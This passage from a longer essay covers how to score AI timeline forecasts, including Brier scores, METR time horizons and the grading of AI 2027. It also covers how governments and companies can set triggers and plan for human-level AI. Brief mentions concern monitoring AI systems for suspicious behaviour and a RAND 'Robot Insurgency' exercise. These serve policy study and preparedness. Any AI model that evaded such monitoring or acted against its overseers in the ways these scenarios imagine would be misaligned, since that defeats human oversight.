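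The usual measure is the Brier score. It is the average, over all N events, of the squared difference between the forecast p and the outcome o (1 or 0):

Brier score = (1 / N) × Σ (p − o)²

| By the end of April | Happened? | Anna's forecast | Her penalty | Her brother's forecast | His penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The bank grants the loan | No | 60% | 0.36 | 20% | 0.04 |
| Anna buys a van | Yes | 40% | 0.36 | 80% | 0.04 |
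| She passes the inspection | Yes | 70% | 0.09 | 60% | 0.16 |
| **Brier score** | | | **0.27** | | **0.08** |

A perfect score is 0 and the worst possible is 1. Someone who answered 50% every time would get 0.25, so Anna did slightly worse. But two of her penalties come from a single mistake, because she was always going to buy the van if the bank said no. Milestones on a map of HLMI are often linked in the same way, so ten of them may amount to only three or four separate tests.

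Luck also has a large effect on the score when there are few milestones. If a forecaster correctly gives each of ten independent milestones a 70% chance, five or fewer will still arrive about 15% of the time.

Timing can also bias the score. If a milestone forecast for 2030 arrives in 2026, we know immediately that the forecast was too slow, but we can't tell that it was too fast until 2030 has passed without the milestone. Counting only the surprises so far therefore tends to make forecasters look too cautious. Scoring every question whose deadline has passed, whatever the outcome, is fairer.

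### The 2022 tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament asked 169 superforecasters and experts for forecasts between June and October 2022, just before the release of ChatGPT. Of the tournament's 172 questions, 38 have resolved, including four about AI. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the results for these 38.

| What happened | Superforecasters' probability | Experts' probability |
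|---|---|---|
| AI reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| The score that AI achieved on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| The score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| The score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| **Average** | **9.7%** | **24.6%** |

Treating each row as a single yes-or-no forecast gives the superforecasters a Brier score of 0.82 and the experts 0.58. Both scores are very poor, but the list includes only events that happened, so the scoring can only penalise low probabilities. The four questions are also closely related, so the errors are more like one large mistake about the speed of AI than four independent ones.

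The same people were too optimistic about climate technology. The superforecasters' median forecast for the 2024 price of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $4.50 a kilogram and the experts' was $3.50, but the price was $7.50. A general rule such as "technology moves faster than people think" would therefore have improved the AI forecasts and made the climate ones worse.

Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate. Individual forecasters did not beat two simple formulas, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. The formulas had an advantage because many questions were about rare events or things that change slowly. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than individual forecasts, but even the median did not clearly beat the extended trend. People who draw a map of HLMI should run the same comparison,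 because the map's extra detail is not yet justified if it predicts milestones no better than an extended trend.

### Later panels

Many forecasters who answered after ChatGPT's release repeated the mistake. Todd (2026) checked several forecasts from the LEAP panel, of which he is a member, in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. In August 2025 he predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. He was more optimistic than most of the panel. The actual score was 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have $90 billion in combined annualised revenue by the end of 2026, and the companies had passed that by July.

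Mathematics produced the largest errors. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median respondent expected AI to solve a problem on the level of the Millennium Prize Problems in about 2054. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved one in September 2026. LEAP's experts came closer, giving a median 60% chance that AI would solve or substantially help to solve one by 2040. Todd himself had given it a 7% chance of happening by the end of 2027.

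The errors ran in both directions. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* analyses a survey by the group AI Digest. Respondents underestimated AI companies' revenue by about half, but overestimated the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software faults, predicting 88% when it was 81%. Todd also notes that most forecasters, himself included, correctly expected little effect on economic output or employment by now.

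He blames his early errors mainly on not knowing which of two trends would hold. AI had been improving faster since 2024 than before, and in early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster pace would last. He often forecast a pace halfway between the two, but the faster one continued.

### Time horizons as position markers

The best-known measure of that trend is the time horizon, which METR introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and has AI agents attempt the same tasks. It then fits a curve showing how the agents' success rate falls as the human time rises, and finds the task length at which they succeed half the time. A five-hour horizon describes the difficulty of the tasks, measured by how long they take people, and the agent may finish them much sooner.

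The horizon was about an hour in March 2025. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that public models had reached up to 27 hours by November 2026, and that the horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) had described a doubling every seven months since 2019, and possibly every four months in 2024. Starting from one hour, 20 months of growth would give about 7 hours at the seven-month rate and 32 hours at the four-month rate. The November figure is much closer to the four-month projection.

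The growth rate of AI time horizons is more reliable than any single horizon estimate. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reworked the analysis to allow for uncertainty in how long tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short. The same tenfold increase in horizon can also represent different amounts of progress. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that tasks get hardly any harder for AI as the time they take humans rises from 2 to 30 minutes, so going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

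Even a perfect METR measurement would show progress on only part of a map. METR's headline tasks have answers that a program can check, and developers can train models directly on such tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two tests that need judgement. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff considered useful. In the other, models graded philosophical arguments less well than people did. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from the work of Epoch AI, a research group, and none met the group's standard for an employee. Software tasks also don't measure progress in robotics, which matters if HLMI includes manual work.

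Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that the usual charts are misleading even about research. He compares them with figures OpenAI and Google have released about their internal tasks. He estimates that the charts imply a horizon of 26.7 hours at 80% reliability on 1 September, which is 133 times his central estimate of about 12 minutes for OpenAI.

The 26.7 hours is extrapolated from a different index and looks too high, because METR's best reading in November was 27 hours at 50% reliability, and a model's 80% horizon has to be shorter than its 50% horizon. The gap is still large without that figure, since METR's 80% reading for Anthropic's Mythos preview in May was 3 hours 6 minutes, about 15 times as long as 12 minutes. This comparison is rough because different companies built the models, but it supports Naam's main point that ordinary work is much messier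 than a benchmark.

Forecasters also have to decide what horizon corresponds to a milestone. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo lowered his estimate of the 80% horizon needed for an automated coder from three years to one, because a new model had impressed him. He estimated at the time that the horizon was doubling every four months, so that change alone brings the milestone forward by about six months. The AI Futures Project later said it was unclear whether any finite horizon would be enough.

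### How AI 2027 has scored

*AI 2027* contains enough numbers and dates for people to grade it, and its authors have done so repeatedly, estimating how fast each measure has moved compared with the scenario. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (AI Futures Project, February 2026) found that progress on the numerical predictions was about 65% as fast as in the scenario, and that most of the qualitative predictions were on schedule.

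| Prediction | In the story | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualised revenue, end of 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company worth $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Leader's advantage over its American rivals | 3 to 9 months | 0 to 2 months |
| Leading company's annualised revenue, September 2026 | $38 billion | About $65 billion |

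The last row comes from Todd and the others from the February grading.

The overall score depends on how the predictions are averaged. Seven of the 15 numerical predictions were about computing power, so the graders averaged by category to keep those seven from dominating. Averaging the predictions individually would have given 75%, and taking their median would have given 84%. The score also depends on which version of a prediction is graded. METR's 80% time horizon was at 1.04 times the pace of a central trajectory from the authors' model, but only 0.66 times the pace of the published trajectory, which contained an error.

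Lifland and Kokotajlo raised the estimate to about 75% in July, and the August update put it at 70% to 90%. For that update they dropped some old predictions, including the mid-2025 benchmark scores, where progress had been surprisingly slow. Some of the rise may therefore come from the change in what they counted. It would be better to settle the list of predictions and their weights before the results come in.

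Outside graders have reached similar figures. Todd calls the scenario one of the most accurate forecasts he examined. According to Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Finds "AI 2027" Forecast Broadly on Track for Capabilities* (2026), the consultant Johannes Haus divided the story into 66 testable hypotheses and until recently put progress at about 70% of its pace. *MIT Technology Review* found the story largely right about data-centre spending, power use, coding and hacking, but wrong about society, since the stock market had not risen by 30% and no crowd of 10,000 had protested against AI in Washington. In its August update, the AI Futures Project said its biggest error was about public attention to AI, which had not increased in the survey it had chosen as a measure. It wondered, though, whether another measure would have been better. It also judged the mid-2026 part of the story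 more of a miss, because the Chinese government had apparently not merged the country's AI projects.

### How the authors' dates have moved

During 2025 the authors moved their dates later. Since then they have moved them earlier, first gradually and then abruptly.

| Forecast | Milestone | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of 2026 | Automated coder | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
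| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 | 2027 |

A company with a superhuman AI researcher would rather rely on AI alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. This is a more advanced milestone than an automated coder, so the last change is even larger than it looks. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) also gives a 35% to 65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks before 2028. All of this assumes that nobody deliberately slows development.

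The main reason for the change was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it had historically (plausible range 1.3 to 3 times), and guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues calculate that AI alone had sped up progress by a factor of 1.7, a level the story reaches five months later.

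Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR also says much of what it saw had several plausible interpretations. Revising a forecast in response is reasonable, but the size of this revision depends heavily on one uncertain estimate about one company.

### Wrong about pace or wrong about route

If events follow a scenario's sequence but take longer, stretching its calendar can correct it. *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, has AI go from automating coding to superintelligence during 2027, 21 to 32 months after publication. At 65% of the pace, those figures become 32 and 49 months (21 / 0.65 and 32 / 0.65), or late 2027 to mid-2029. The AI Futures Project got the same dates in its February grading, then moved them later because it expected growth in computing power to slow.

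Stretching a map's timeline doesn't change the order of its milestones. Researchers in 2023 expected AI to wire a house before it could prove theorems for the top journals, and they would have been wrong about that order however fast progress went. A mapmaker can score the order by taking every pair of milestones and counting how many arrived in the predicted order. Five milestones make ten pairs. If all five come two years late but all ten pairs are in the right order, the map has the wrong pace. If half the pairs are reversed, the links between the milestones are probably wrong too. If a milestone arrives before another that was supposed to be necessary for it, that one reversed pair refutes the arrow between them.

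Progress can also take a route that isn't on the map, as it did after the 2009 workshop in Knoxville. People often notice this only when they try to match events to milestones and find important developments that match none of them, so it is worth keeping a list of such developments.

The errors in *AI 2027* so far have mostly been about pace. As it predicted, AI automated a good deal of coding and then began to speed up research. But a single figure for pace hides large differences between measures. Revenue exceeded the prediction, while SWE-bench scores rose only about a fifth as much as predicted, which suggests that the scenario tied commercial success too closely to benchmark scores. AI research also accelerated without a merger of China's projects, so the merger wasn't a necessary step.

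### A revision by Bayes' rule

When a milestone is reached, the forecaster can use Bayes' rule to update the probability of each route. This means multiplying each route's old probability by how likely the milestone was on that route, then rescaling the results so that they add up to 100%.

Suppose a forecaster gives a 40% chance that scaling current methods will be enough for HLMI and a 60% chance that HLMI will require a missing ingredient. Her milestone is a training run, by the end of 2028, that is ten times as large as its predecessor and brings clear gains on new kinds of task without a new learning method. She considers this 80% likely if scaling is enough and 20% likely if it isn't, and the milestone is later met.

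| Route | Before | Chance of the milestone | Product | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scaling | 40% | 80% | 32% | 73% |
| Missing ingredient | 60% | 20% | 12% | 27% |
| **Total** | **100%** | | **44%** | **100%** |

The 73% is 32 / 44. If the deadline had passed without the milestone, the products would have been 8% and 48%, and the probability of scaling would have fallen to 14%. If she gives HLMI a 60% chance by 2035 on the scaling route and 30% on the other, the update to 73% raises her overall forecast from 42% to 52%.

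Nobody can say how likely the milestone was on the branch of unknown routes. Using the average of the milestone's chances on the other branches, here 44%, leaves the probability of the unknown branch unchanged, which seems a fair default.

Forecasters can apply the same rule to their models. In August, the AI Futures Project had used three methods to estimate when the automated coder would arrive, and was somewhat encouraged that they agreed. Less than three months later, the speed-up was estimated at 1.7 times, which had a chance of less than 4% under even the most aggressive version of the project's model. Suppose the project had been 90% confident in the model and had given a 10% chance to an alternative under which the speed-up was 40% likely. Multiplying each confidence by the chance of the speed-up gives 3.6% for the model and 4% for the alternative, so the project's confidence in the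 model should have fallen to about 47%.

Lifland and colleagues responded in part by keeping only the model's simulated futures that matched the speed-up, which gave a median of February 2027 for the superhuman researcher. But these futures were rare cases in a model that had just failed a test, so they deserve less trust than the same number of ordinary ones. The team also made simpler extrapolations, which gave dates from mid-2027 to mid-2028. They looked for the reason the model had failed but reached no firm conclusion.

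### When the test wears out

The arithmetic above assumes that the forecaster can tell whether the milestone has arrived. This is harder with benchmarks, because leading benchmarks often saturate within two years, as Sarma and colleagues point out, and models may have seen the questions during training. Suppose the forecaster's test is positive 90% of the time when the milestone has arrived, but also 30% of the time when it hasn't. A positive result is then 78% likely if scaling is enough (0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.3) and 42% likely if it isn't (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.3). It should raise the probability that scaling is enough from 40% to only 55%, instead of the 73% that would follow if the forecaster knew the milestone had arrived.

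Saturation can also make a forecast impossible to score. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) describes her January prediction that the best 50% time horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. By February METR had measured about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, but the model had solved so many of the longest tasks that the true value could have been anywhere from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who now works at METR, decided her forecast was much too low and guessed more than 100 hours instead. November's reading of up to 27 hours looks closer to her original forecast, but METR had added harder tasks by then, so nobody can say for certain which forecast was better.

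She also doubts that the scale will remain useful. Debugging one fault is a single hour-long task, but a year-long project is usually a collection of shorter tasks that a team can divide up. If AI agents learn to divide work this way, a system that reliably handles 80-hour tasks might manage projects of almost any length, and the horizon would no longer measure how much progress remains.

Comparing people with and without AI is an alternative to benchmarks, but that is becoming difficult too. Newsroom America recounts a METR trial in which experienced developers thought AI had made them 20% faster when it had actually made them 19% slower. For a later study, METR could not find enough developers willing to work without AI. If companies start keeping their best models for internal use, outsiders may not see the important milestones.

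### Forecasts that change the outcome

A forecast of HLMI can influence whether it comes true. For example, a prediction that research will be automated in 2027 may persuade investors to fund the work to automate it, which makes that outcome more likely. Sarma and colleagues count investment in AI as useful evidence because investors have their own money at stake, but it is weaker evidence if those investors have read the same forecasts.

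A warning can have the opposite effect and prevent what it predicts. Lifland and colleagues combine their new dates with a call to pause or slow frontier development. If governments agreed and no superhuman researcher appeared in 2027, the forecast would look wrong because people had believed it. Since August the AI Futures Project has therefore made its forecasts conditional on development going as fast as is technically feasible. This separates the technical claim from the political one, but if a warning succeeds in slowing development, the forecast can't be scored. Forecasters can partly get around this by also giving an unconditional probability for what will actually happen.

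### Waiting for the long-range answers

In the 2022 tournament, participants' accuracy on near-term questions did not show whose long-range forecasts to trust. The Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between short-run accuracy and estimates of existential risk by 2100, so accurate and inaccurate forecasters gave much the same range of estimates.

More of the tournament's questions will resolve in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. A yes would favour the experts' view by nine to one, but a no would be very weak evidence, favouring the superforecasters' view by only 99 to 91. Questions on which the two groups gave 30% and 70% would usually provide more evidence, because either answer would favour one group's view by seven to three.

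## Using a map to make decisions

Governments, companies and research funders have to decide what to do about HLMI before anyone knows which forecasts are right. They can use a map to test each option against every path, then carry out the options that do tolerably well on all of them. They can prepare the other options and wait to use them until an agreed event, called a trigger, shows that they are needed.

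Anna did this while she waited for the bank. She would need a food hygiene certificate for either a shop or a van, so she applied for one at once. Tables would be useless in a van, so she picked some out but didn't order them. When the bank refused the loan, she had lost only the afternoon she spent choosing tables.

### Three paths and three options

Suppose a government is deciding in early 2027 how to prepare for HLMI. Its advisers reduce their map to three paths. AI systems may automate AI research and bring HLMI by 2030, people may find a missing ingredient that brings it in the late 2030s, or the search for a new design may last beyond 2045. The government has three options:

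- **Emergency programme:** build secure test centres, rush through a licensing law, and cut other spending to pay for it.
- **Core capacity:** hire people who can test AI systems, and draft the law without passing it.
- **Wait:** spend the money on other things and look again in 2032.

The advisers score each option from 0 to 100 on each path. An option's average weights each score by the probability of that path.

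| Option | Automated research (25%) | Missing ingredient (50%) | Long search (25%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency programme | 80 | 50 | 20 | 50 |
| Core capacity | 60 | 65 | 60 | 62.5 |
| Wait | 0 | 75 | 90 | 60 |

On the most likely path, waiting is the best choice. But the government can also calculate each option's regret, which is how far its score falls below the best score on the same path.

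| Option | Automated research | Missing ingredient | Long search | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency programme | 0 | 25 | 70 | 70 |
| Core capacity | 20 | 10 | 30 | **30** |
| Wait | 80 | 0 | 0 | 80 |

Core capacity has the smallest worst-case regret, although it isn't the best option on any path. A government that planned only for the most likely path would choose the option with the largest regret.

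Worst-case regret ignores probability, so a path with a one-in-a-million chance counts as much as one with a 50% chance. The average takes probability into account, and by that measure core capacity comes out only slightly ahead. If the chance of automated research fell below about 22%, and the other two paths kept their 2:1 ratio, waiting would have the higher average. The average is the better guide for someone who trusts the probabilities, but forecasts of HLMI have moved by a decade or more between surveys, so it makes sense to check the regrets too. Both methods depend on judgement, because the scores reflect an opinion about how bad it is to be unprepared compared with wasting money.

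The government could also combine options by building core capacity now and launching the emergency programme only if AI begins to automate AI research. If it launches the programme in time, core capacity might score 75 instead of 60 on the first path, which would raise its average to about 66.

Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, propose a strategy of this kind for the United States. Their goal is to avoid strategic disaster whatever course AI takes, rather than to win the race to advanced AI or slow it down. They recommend measures such as making the AI industry more resilient and preparing to counter rivals' AI-enabled weapons.

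### RAND's advice

Sarma and colleagues advise decision-makers to use forecasts to structure scenarios instead of planning around a single date, mainly because the forecasting methods are immature. Few people have independently tested the influential models, and experts may keep disagreeing until events show who was right. Planners who wait for agreement may therefore wait too long, but they can already ask which futures are plausible, serious and poorly prepared for.

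Some people argue that governments should simply plan for early arrival, because being unprepared would do more harm than preparing too soon. Taken to extremes, this argument could justify almost any precaution. Sarma and colleagues reply that premature rules also do harm, which is easy to overlook because it is spread out and delayed. Small companies may struggle to comply, and researchers may abandon projects that nobody ever hears about.

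They recommend starting with investments that are useful on any timeline, such as technical staff, the ability to test AI systems, and forums for international coordination. Other policies depend on the timeline. Strict near-term safety requirements make sense if AGI is close, while a wait-and-see approach to jobs makes sense if it is not.

The evidence governments should act on also depends on the policy. For security, they should respond to what a system can do, because a model that can help design a dangerous pathogen is a concern before anyone sells it. They can wait to help workers until the effects on jobs and wages are visible, but retraining and benefits take years to set up, so governments have to start building them before those effects appear.

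Sarma and colleagues also want forecasters to ask conditional questions tied to choices. A minister who hears that HLMI has a 30% chance of arriving by 2032 doesn't know whether a licensing law would change that. A more useful forecast would put the chance at 30% without the law and 20% with it.

But such questions need careful wording. Governments are more likely to pass a strict law if AI is advancing alarmingly fast, so a forecaster might give HLMI a higher chance in worlds where the law passes, even if the law slows development. The question should be what would happen if the same government, facing the same evidence, did or did not pass the law.

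This advice is sensible, but it rests on a review of other people's work rather than a test of which governments prepare best. Language models did most of the drafting, and the researchers directed, checked and revised their work.

### How close the example triggers were

Sarma and colleagues suggest that planners should reconsider a long timeline if AI systems either complete multiweek software projects on their own or substantially automate more than half of AI research. Neither condition is precise enough to say whether it had been met by late 2026.

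If the time horizon of public models kept growing at its recent pace from November's 27 hours, it would reach two working weeks, or about 80 hours, in about May 2027. That suggests the first trigger was about six months away. However, AI systems had already translated a 500,000-line program into another language in under two weeks, which would surely have taken a person much longer. On that evidence, the trigger had already been met. Judged by messy everyday work, where Naam's estimates of the horizon are far shorter, it could still be years away.

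A usable version of the trigger would specify the kind of project, the success rate and who judges the results. For example, an outside tester might choose ten varied projects that each took an experienced engineer at least two weeks. The trigger would be met if an AI system completed eight of them acceptably without help.

The second trigger is harder to measure. The figure of 1.7 that Lifland and colleagues calculated for Anthropic is a speed-up, not a share of research. In the simplest model, AI does a share s of the work instantly, people do the rest at their old pace, and

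speed-up = 1 / (1 − s)

If AI did its part instantly, automating half of the work would double the pace, and a speed-up of 1.7 would correspond to automating about 41%. If AI takes some time, its share must be larger to produce the same speed-up, so AI may already have been doing more than half of the work at Anthropic. The share could also be smaller if AI mainly helped people choose better experiments.

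The speed-up is also uncertain. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR's estimates of the overall acceleration ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how it analysed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 when it included other laboratories' models. It seems likely that the second trigger was close to being met at one leading company, and that outsiders couldn't tell whether it had been met there or across the field.

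Sarma and colleagues warn against treating such indicators as "trip wires" that automatically set off a response. They point out that policy has not changed dramatically even though AI systems have passed professional exams and beaten tests designed to last for years. They conclude that thresholds are hard to specify in advance and that the right response depends on the circumstances.

The same history could support the opposite conclusion. Perhaps policy changed so little because nobody had agreed beforehand what should happen. A reasonable compromise is to make the review automatic but leave the response open. For example, officials might have to meet within 30 days of a trigger and publish their reasons if they decide to do nothing.

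### Rehearsing the decision

RAND uses its "Day After AGI" exercises to test how people would respond to crises. Girven, a member of the team, says they ran the exercises 52 times in about a year, using nine scenarios. The players were policymakers, researchers, technologists and industry leaders. They logged more than 1,400 player-hours in total, which works out to about 13 players per two-hour session.

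*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on six runs of one scenario. A facilitator plays the US National Security Advisor, and the players recommend what the President should do. They first learn from intelligence reports that China's leaders have decided to spend $200 billion to achieve AGI within 12 months. Then a leading American company announces that it has crossed a performance threshold it considers AGI, and asks the government for direct support.

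The players' advice depended on how much time they thought the government had, which depended on what they meant by AGI. Those who thought the first country to build AGI would gain a lasting advantage wanted a more aggressive response that would require the government to bypass its usual procedures. Players who worried most about falling behind China wanted to speed up American development or hinder China's. Those who worried most about safety were more willing to give up some of America's lead to reach an understanding with China.

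Players also had to judge whether the company's claim was true, and they wanted the government to be able to assess such claims quickly. This is a good argument for the core capacity option in the invented table, because a government would need people who can test AI systems whichever side of the debate it took.

The exercises show which beliefs go with which recommendations, but not whether the beliefs cause the recommendations. RAND didn't assign definitions of AGI at random, and someone who already favours a hard line on China may be inclined to define AGI as a decisive weapon. An organiser could test whether the definition affects the recommendations by giving half the groups a written definition under which AGI matches ordinary office workers, and the other half one under which it can rapidly improve itself.

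The pattern does recur in a very different crisis. For *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario*, Shenk, Chessen and colleagues (2026) ran ten exercises with 119 participants about a pandemic caused by the accidental release of an AI-generated virus. Recommendations again depended on a few judgements, including whether AI merely adds to existing biological threats or changes them completely. Mapmakers could add such judgements as nodes, because people who agree on every technical milestone may still want opposite policies.

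### A company's trigger in use

AI companies already use triggers in their safety policies. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) describes the threshold that Anthropic's policy sets for AI that speeds up AI research. To meet it, the company must either have a model that could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or "observe or expect" a doubling in the pace of progress, meaning as much progress in one year as it would otherwise make in two. For a doubling to count, it must also be plausible that automation accounts for a substantial part of it, and likely that the trend will bring still greater acceleration.

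On 10 November 2026 Anthropic told investors in a securities filing that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and on "what we expect from future models", not on its observations of current ones. The day before, it had released a model that it did not consider to have met the threshold, though it called that assessment uncertain. The two statements are compatible because the filing was about where the company's research is heading, not about that one model.

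The episode shows why a trigger should count expected progress as well as observed progress. Benchmarks measure models produced by earlier research, so a faster trend appears in the results only after the research has sped up. Anthropic had admitted in an earlier version of the filing that it had noticed one significant acceleration only after it occurred. If the rule had counted only observed progress, the company could have kept waiting for evidence while the acceleration it feared was under way.

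But an expectation is much harder for outsiders to check. Anthropic did not say which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected or when. Its redactions also prevented METR from publishing forecasts for those models. A company with the same rule could lower its expectations to delay declaring that a threshold had been met. To prevent this, the rule could require the company to record its forecast in advance and show it to an outside evaluator.

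The rule should also state how much certainty it requires. In August Anthropic reported that its leading indicators showed an acceleration of less than a factor of 2. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from figures in the private version of the same report. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) called it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold by 15 July, although Zinner notes that most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking that it had not. A difference of 0.03 means nothing when the uncertainty is this large. If the rule had applied whenever a doubling was at least 20% likely, Anthropic and METR would have had less need to argue about whether the estimate was above or below 2.

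Finally, a trigger needs a planned action. According to Zinner, Anthropic's policy includes plans to record critical development work, use AI to look for suspicious behaviour by staff or AI systems, and publish risk reports for outside review. Anthropic also recommends stricter measures for the whole industry, but says it cannot commit to following them alone. When it announced it had met the threshold, it was still "evaluating the implications". Ideally, a company would finish that evaluation before meeting the threshold.

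### Favouring a route

A map can also help people influence which path the world takes. Eth divided the routes into de novo AI, neuromorphic AI and whole brain emulation, and argued in 2017 that emulation would be the safest to reach first. An emulated person would already have human values such as compassion, and psychologists would know something about how to screen for dangerous traits. Neuromorphic AI would be the most dangerous, because it would copy enough of the brain to be messy without inheriting human values.

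Bostrom had objected that de novo AI will eventually be more powerful than any emulation, so a world that starts with emulations must go through two dangerous transitions instead of one. Eth replied that emulations could make the second transition safer. People could choose to emulate especially able and ethical individuals, whose emulations would think much faster than biological humans and could work on making de novo AI safe. He conceded that the argument would weaken if competition selected emulations for profit instead of ethics.

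Eth's advice depends on how the routes are connected. Research on emulation could produce neuromorphic AI first, so he supported speeding up that research only if doing so did not also make neuromorphic AI more likely to come first. In an invented example, the chance of disaster is 5% if emulation comes first, 20% if de novo AI does and 40% if neuromorphic AI does.

| Research programme | Emulation first | De novo first | Neuromorphic first | Chance of disaster |
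|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 94% | 5% | 20.9% |
| Helps emulation only | 2% | 93% | 5% | 20.7% |
| Helps both brain-based routes | 2% | 91% | 7% | 21.1% |

Although the second and third programmes both double the chance of emulation, the second lowers the risk and the third raises it. Eth therefore favoured nanoscale neural probes, which he thought were far more necessary for emulation than for neuromorphic AI.

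This strategy looks weak now because de novo AI is so far ahead that even doubling the chance of emulation hardly changes the total in the table. Eth's reasoning would matter more when choosing between closely matched routes, such as a single powerful model and a society of weaker agents.

### Starting the public debate early

Cremer and Whittlestone wanted to use their canaries, warning signs that experts would identify, to give the public more say over AI. They argue that a small group of companies and government agencies largely decides how AI develops, and that people struggle to influence a technology once it is in wide use. When a canary appears, organisers could bring citizens together in juries, deliberative polls or scenario exercises to discuss what they want to happen next, while the important choices are still open.

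Cremer and Whittlestone cite earlier exercises in which members of the public quickly learned enough about a technology to contribute usefully. They also warn that some consultations merely use the public to approve a decision already made. A citizens' jury on automated research would do the same if it met after a company had automated its research, so its organisers should recruit members and prepare materials before the canary appears.

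### Could a map speed up what it charts?

A map of the paths to HLMI might help people get there faster. A causal graph identifies the milestones that would unlock the most others, information a developer would also want. Backcasting identifies the steps that nobody knows how to take, and an investor could use these to decide which companies to fund.

This has happened in the computer chip industry. Sarma and colleagues describe how Moore's Law began as an observation about progress in chips and became a shared target that companies planned around. Gordon Moore himself called it "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy", because companies knew they would fall behind if they missed it. Anthropic seems to take a similar risk seriously, since it told METR that it made its redactions to remove information that could accelerate other developers.

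The published maps of HLMI have probably done little to speed up its development. Developers built the systems of the 2020s without following the Knoxville map or aiming for the variable-binding canary, and brain emulation remains a small field despite its detailed roadmap. The leading laboratories also know far more about their own obstacles than outside mapmakers do.

This reply is weaker for maps based on confidential evidence and for vivid scenarios that attract investors. Mapmakers can publish the milestones, tests and triggers but withhold unpublished methods. That makes the map harder for outsiders to check, as happened with METR's assessment, so an independent reviewer should see the full version.

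### Late triggers and comfortable futures

A trigger is useless if it leaves too little time to act. Suppose a government needs nine months to prepare for AI systems that complete 80-hour projects. With the time horizon doubling every 3.6 months, it would double 2.5 times in nine months, growing by a factor of about 5.7. The trigger should therefore be a horizon of 14 hours (80 / 5.7). If testers also need two months to measure and publish each result, the trigger should be just under 10 hours. Public models had passed both levels by November 2026, so this government should already have begun preparing.

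Setting triggers earlier also causes more false alarms. The usual answer is to start with cheap, reversible responses, such as hiring testers or rehearsing a plan, and to require stronger evidence for drastic steps. This approach won't help if progress accelerates so sharply that even the early trigger leaves only weeks to respond. Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further over the next year, so it is unsafe to assume the doubling time will stay the same. Sarma and colleagues accept that on the shortest timelines many of their proposed preparations would not be ready, and recommend starting at once with those governments can complete quickly.

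Officials may also use a map to justify what they already wanted to do. Sarma and colleagues warn against basing plans on "comfortable, seemingly probable futures". Using the invented table, a minister who dislikes spending money could decide to wait because the missing-ingredient path is the most likely, and the map would make that decision look more rigorous than it was.

To prevent this, a government could require a written response to every path, including the least convenient, and publish the regret of the option it chooses. Exercises also help, because players can't choose which future they face. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports that one of the players' priorities was a detailed response plan written before the crisis. But designers tend to choose dramatic crises, which may give officials too little practice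 with slow ones. They should sometimes run a dull scenario, in which AI stops improving for five years and the government has to decide whether to keep paying its testers.
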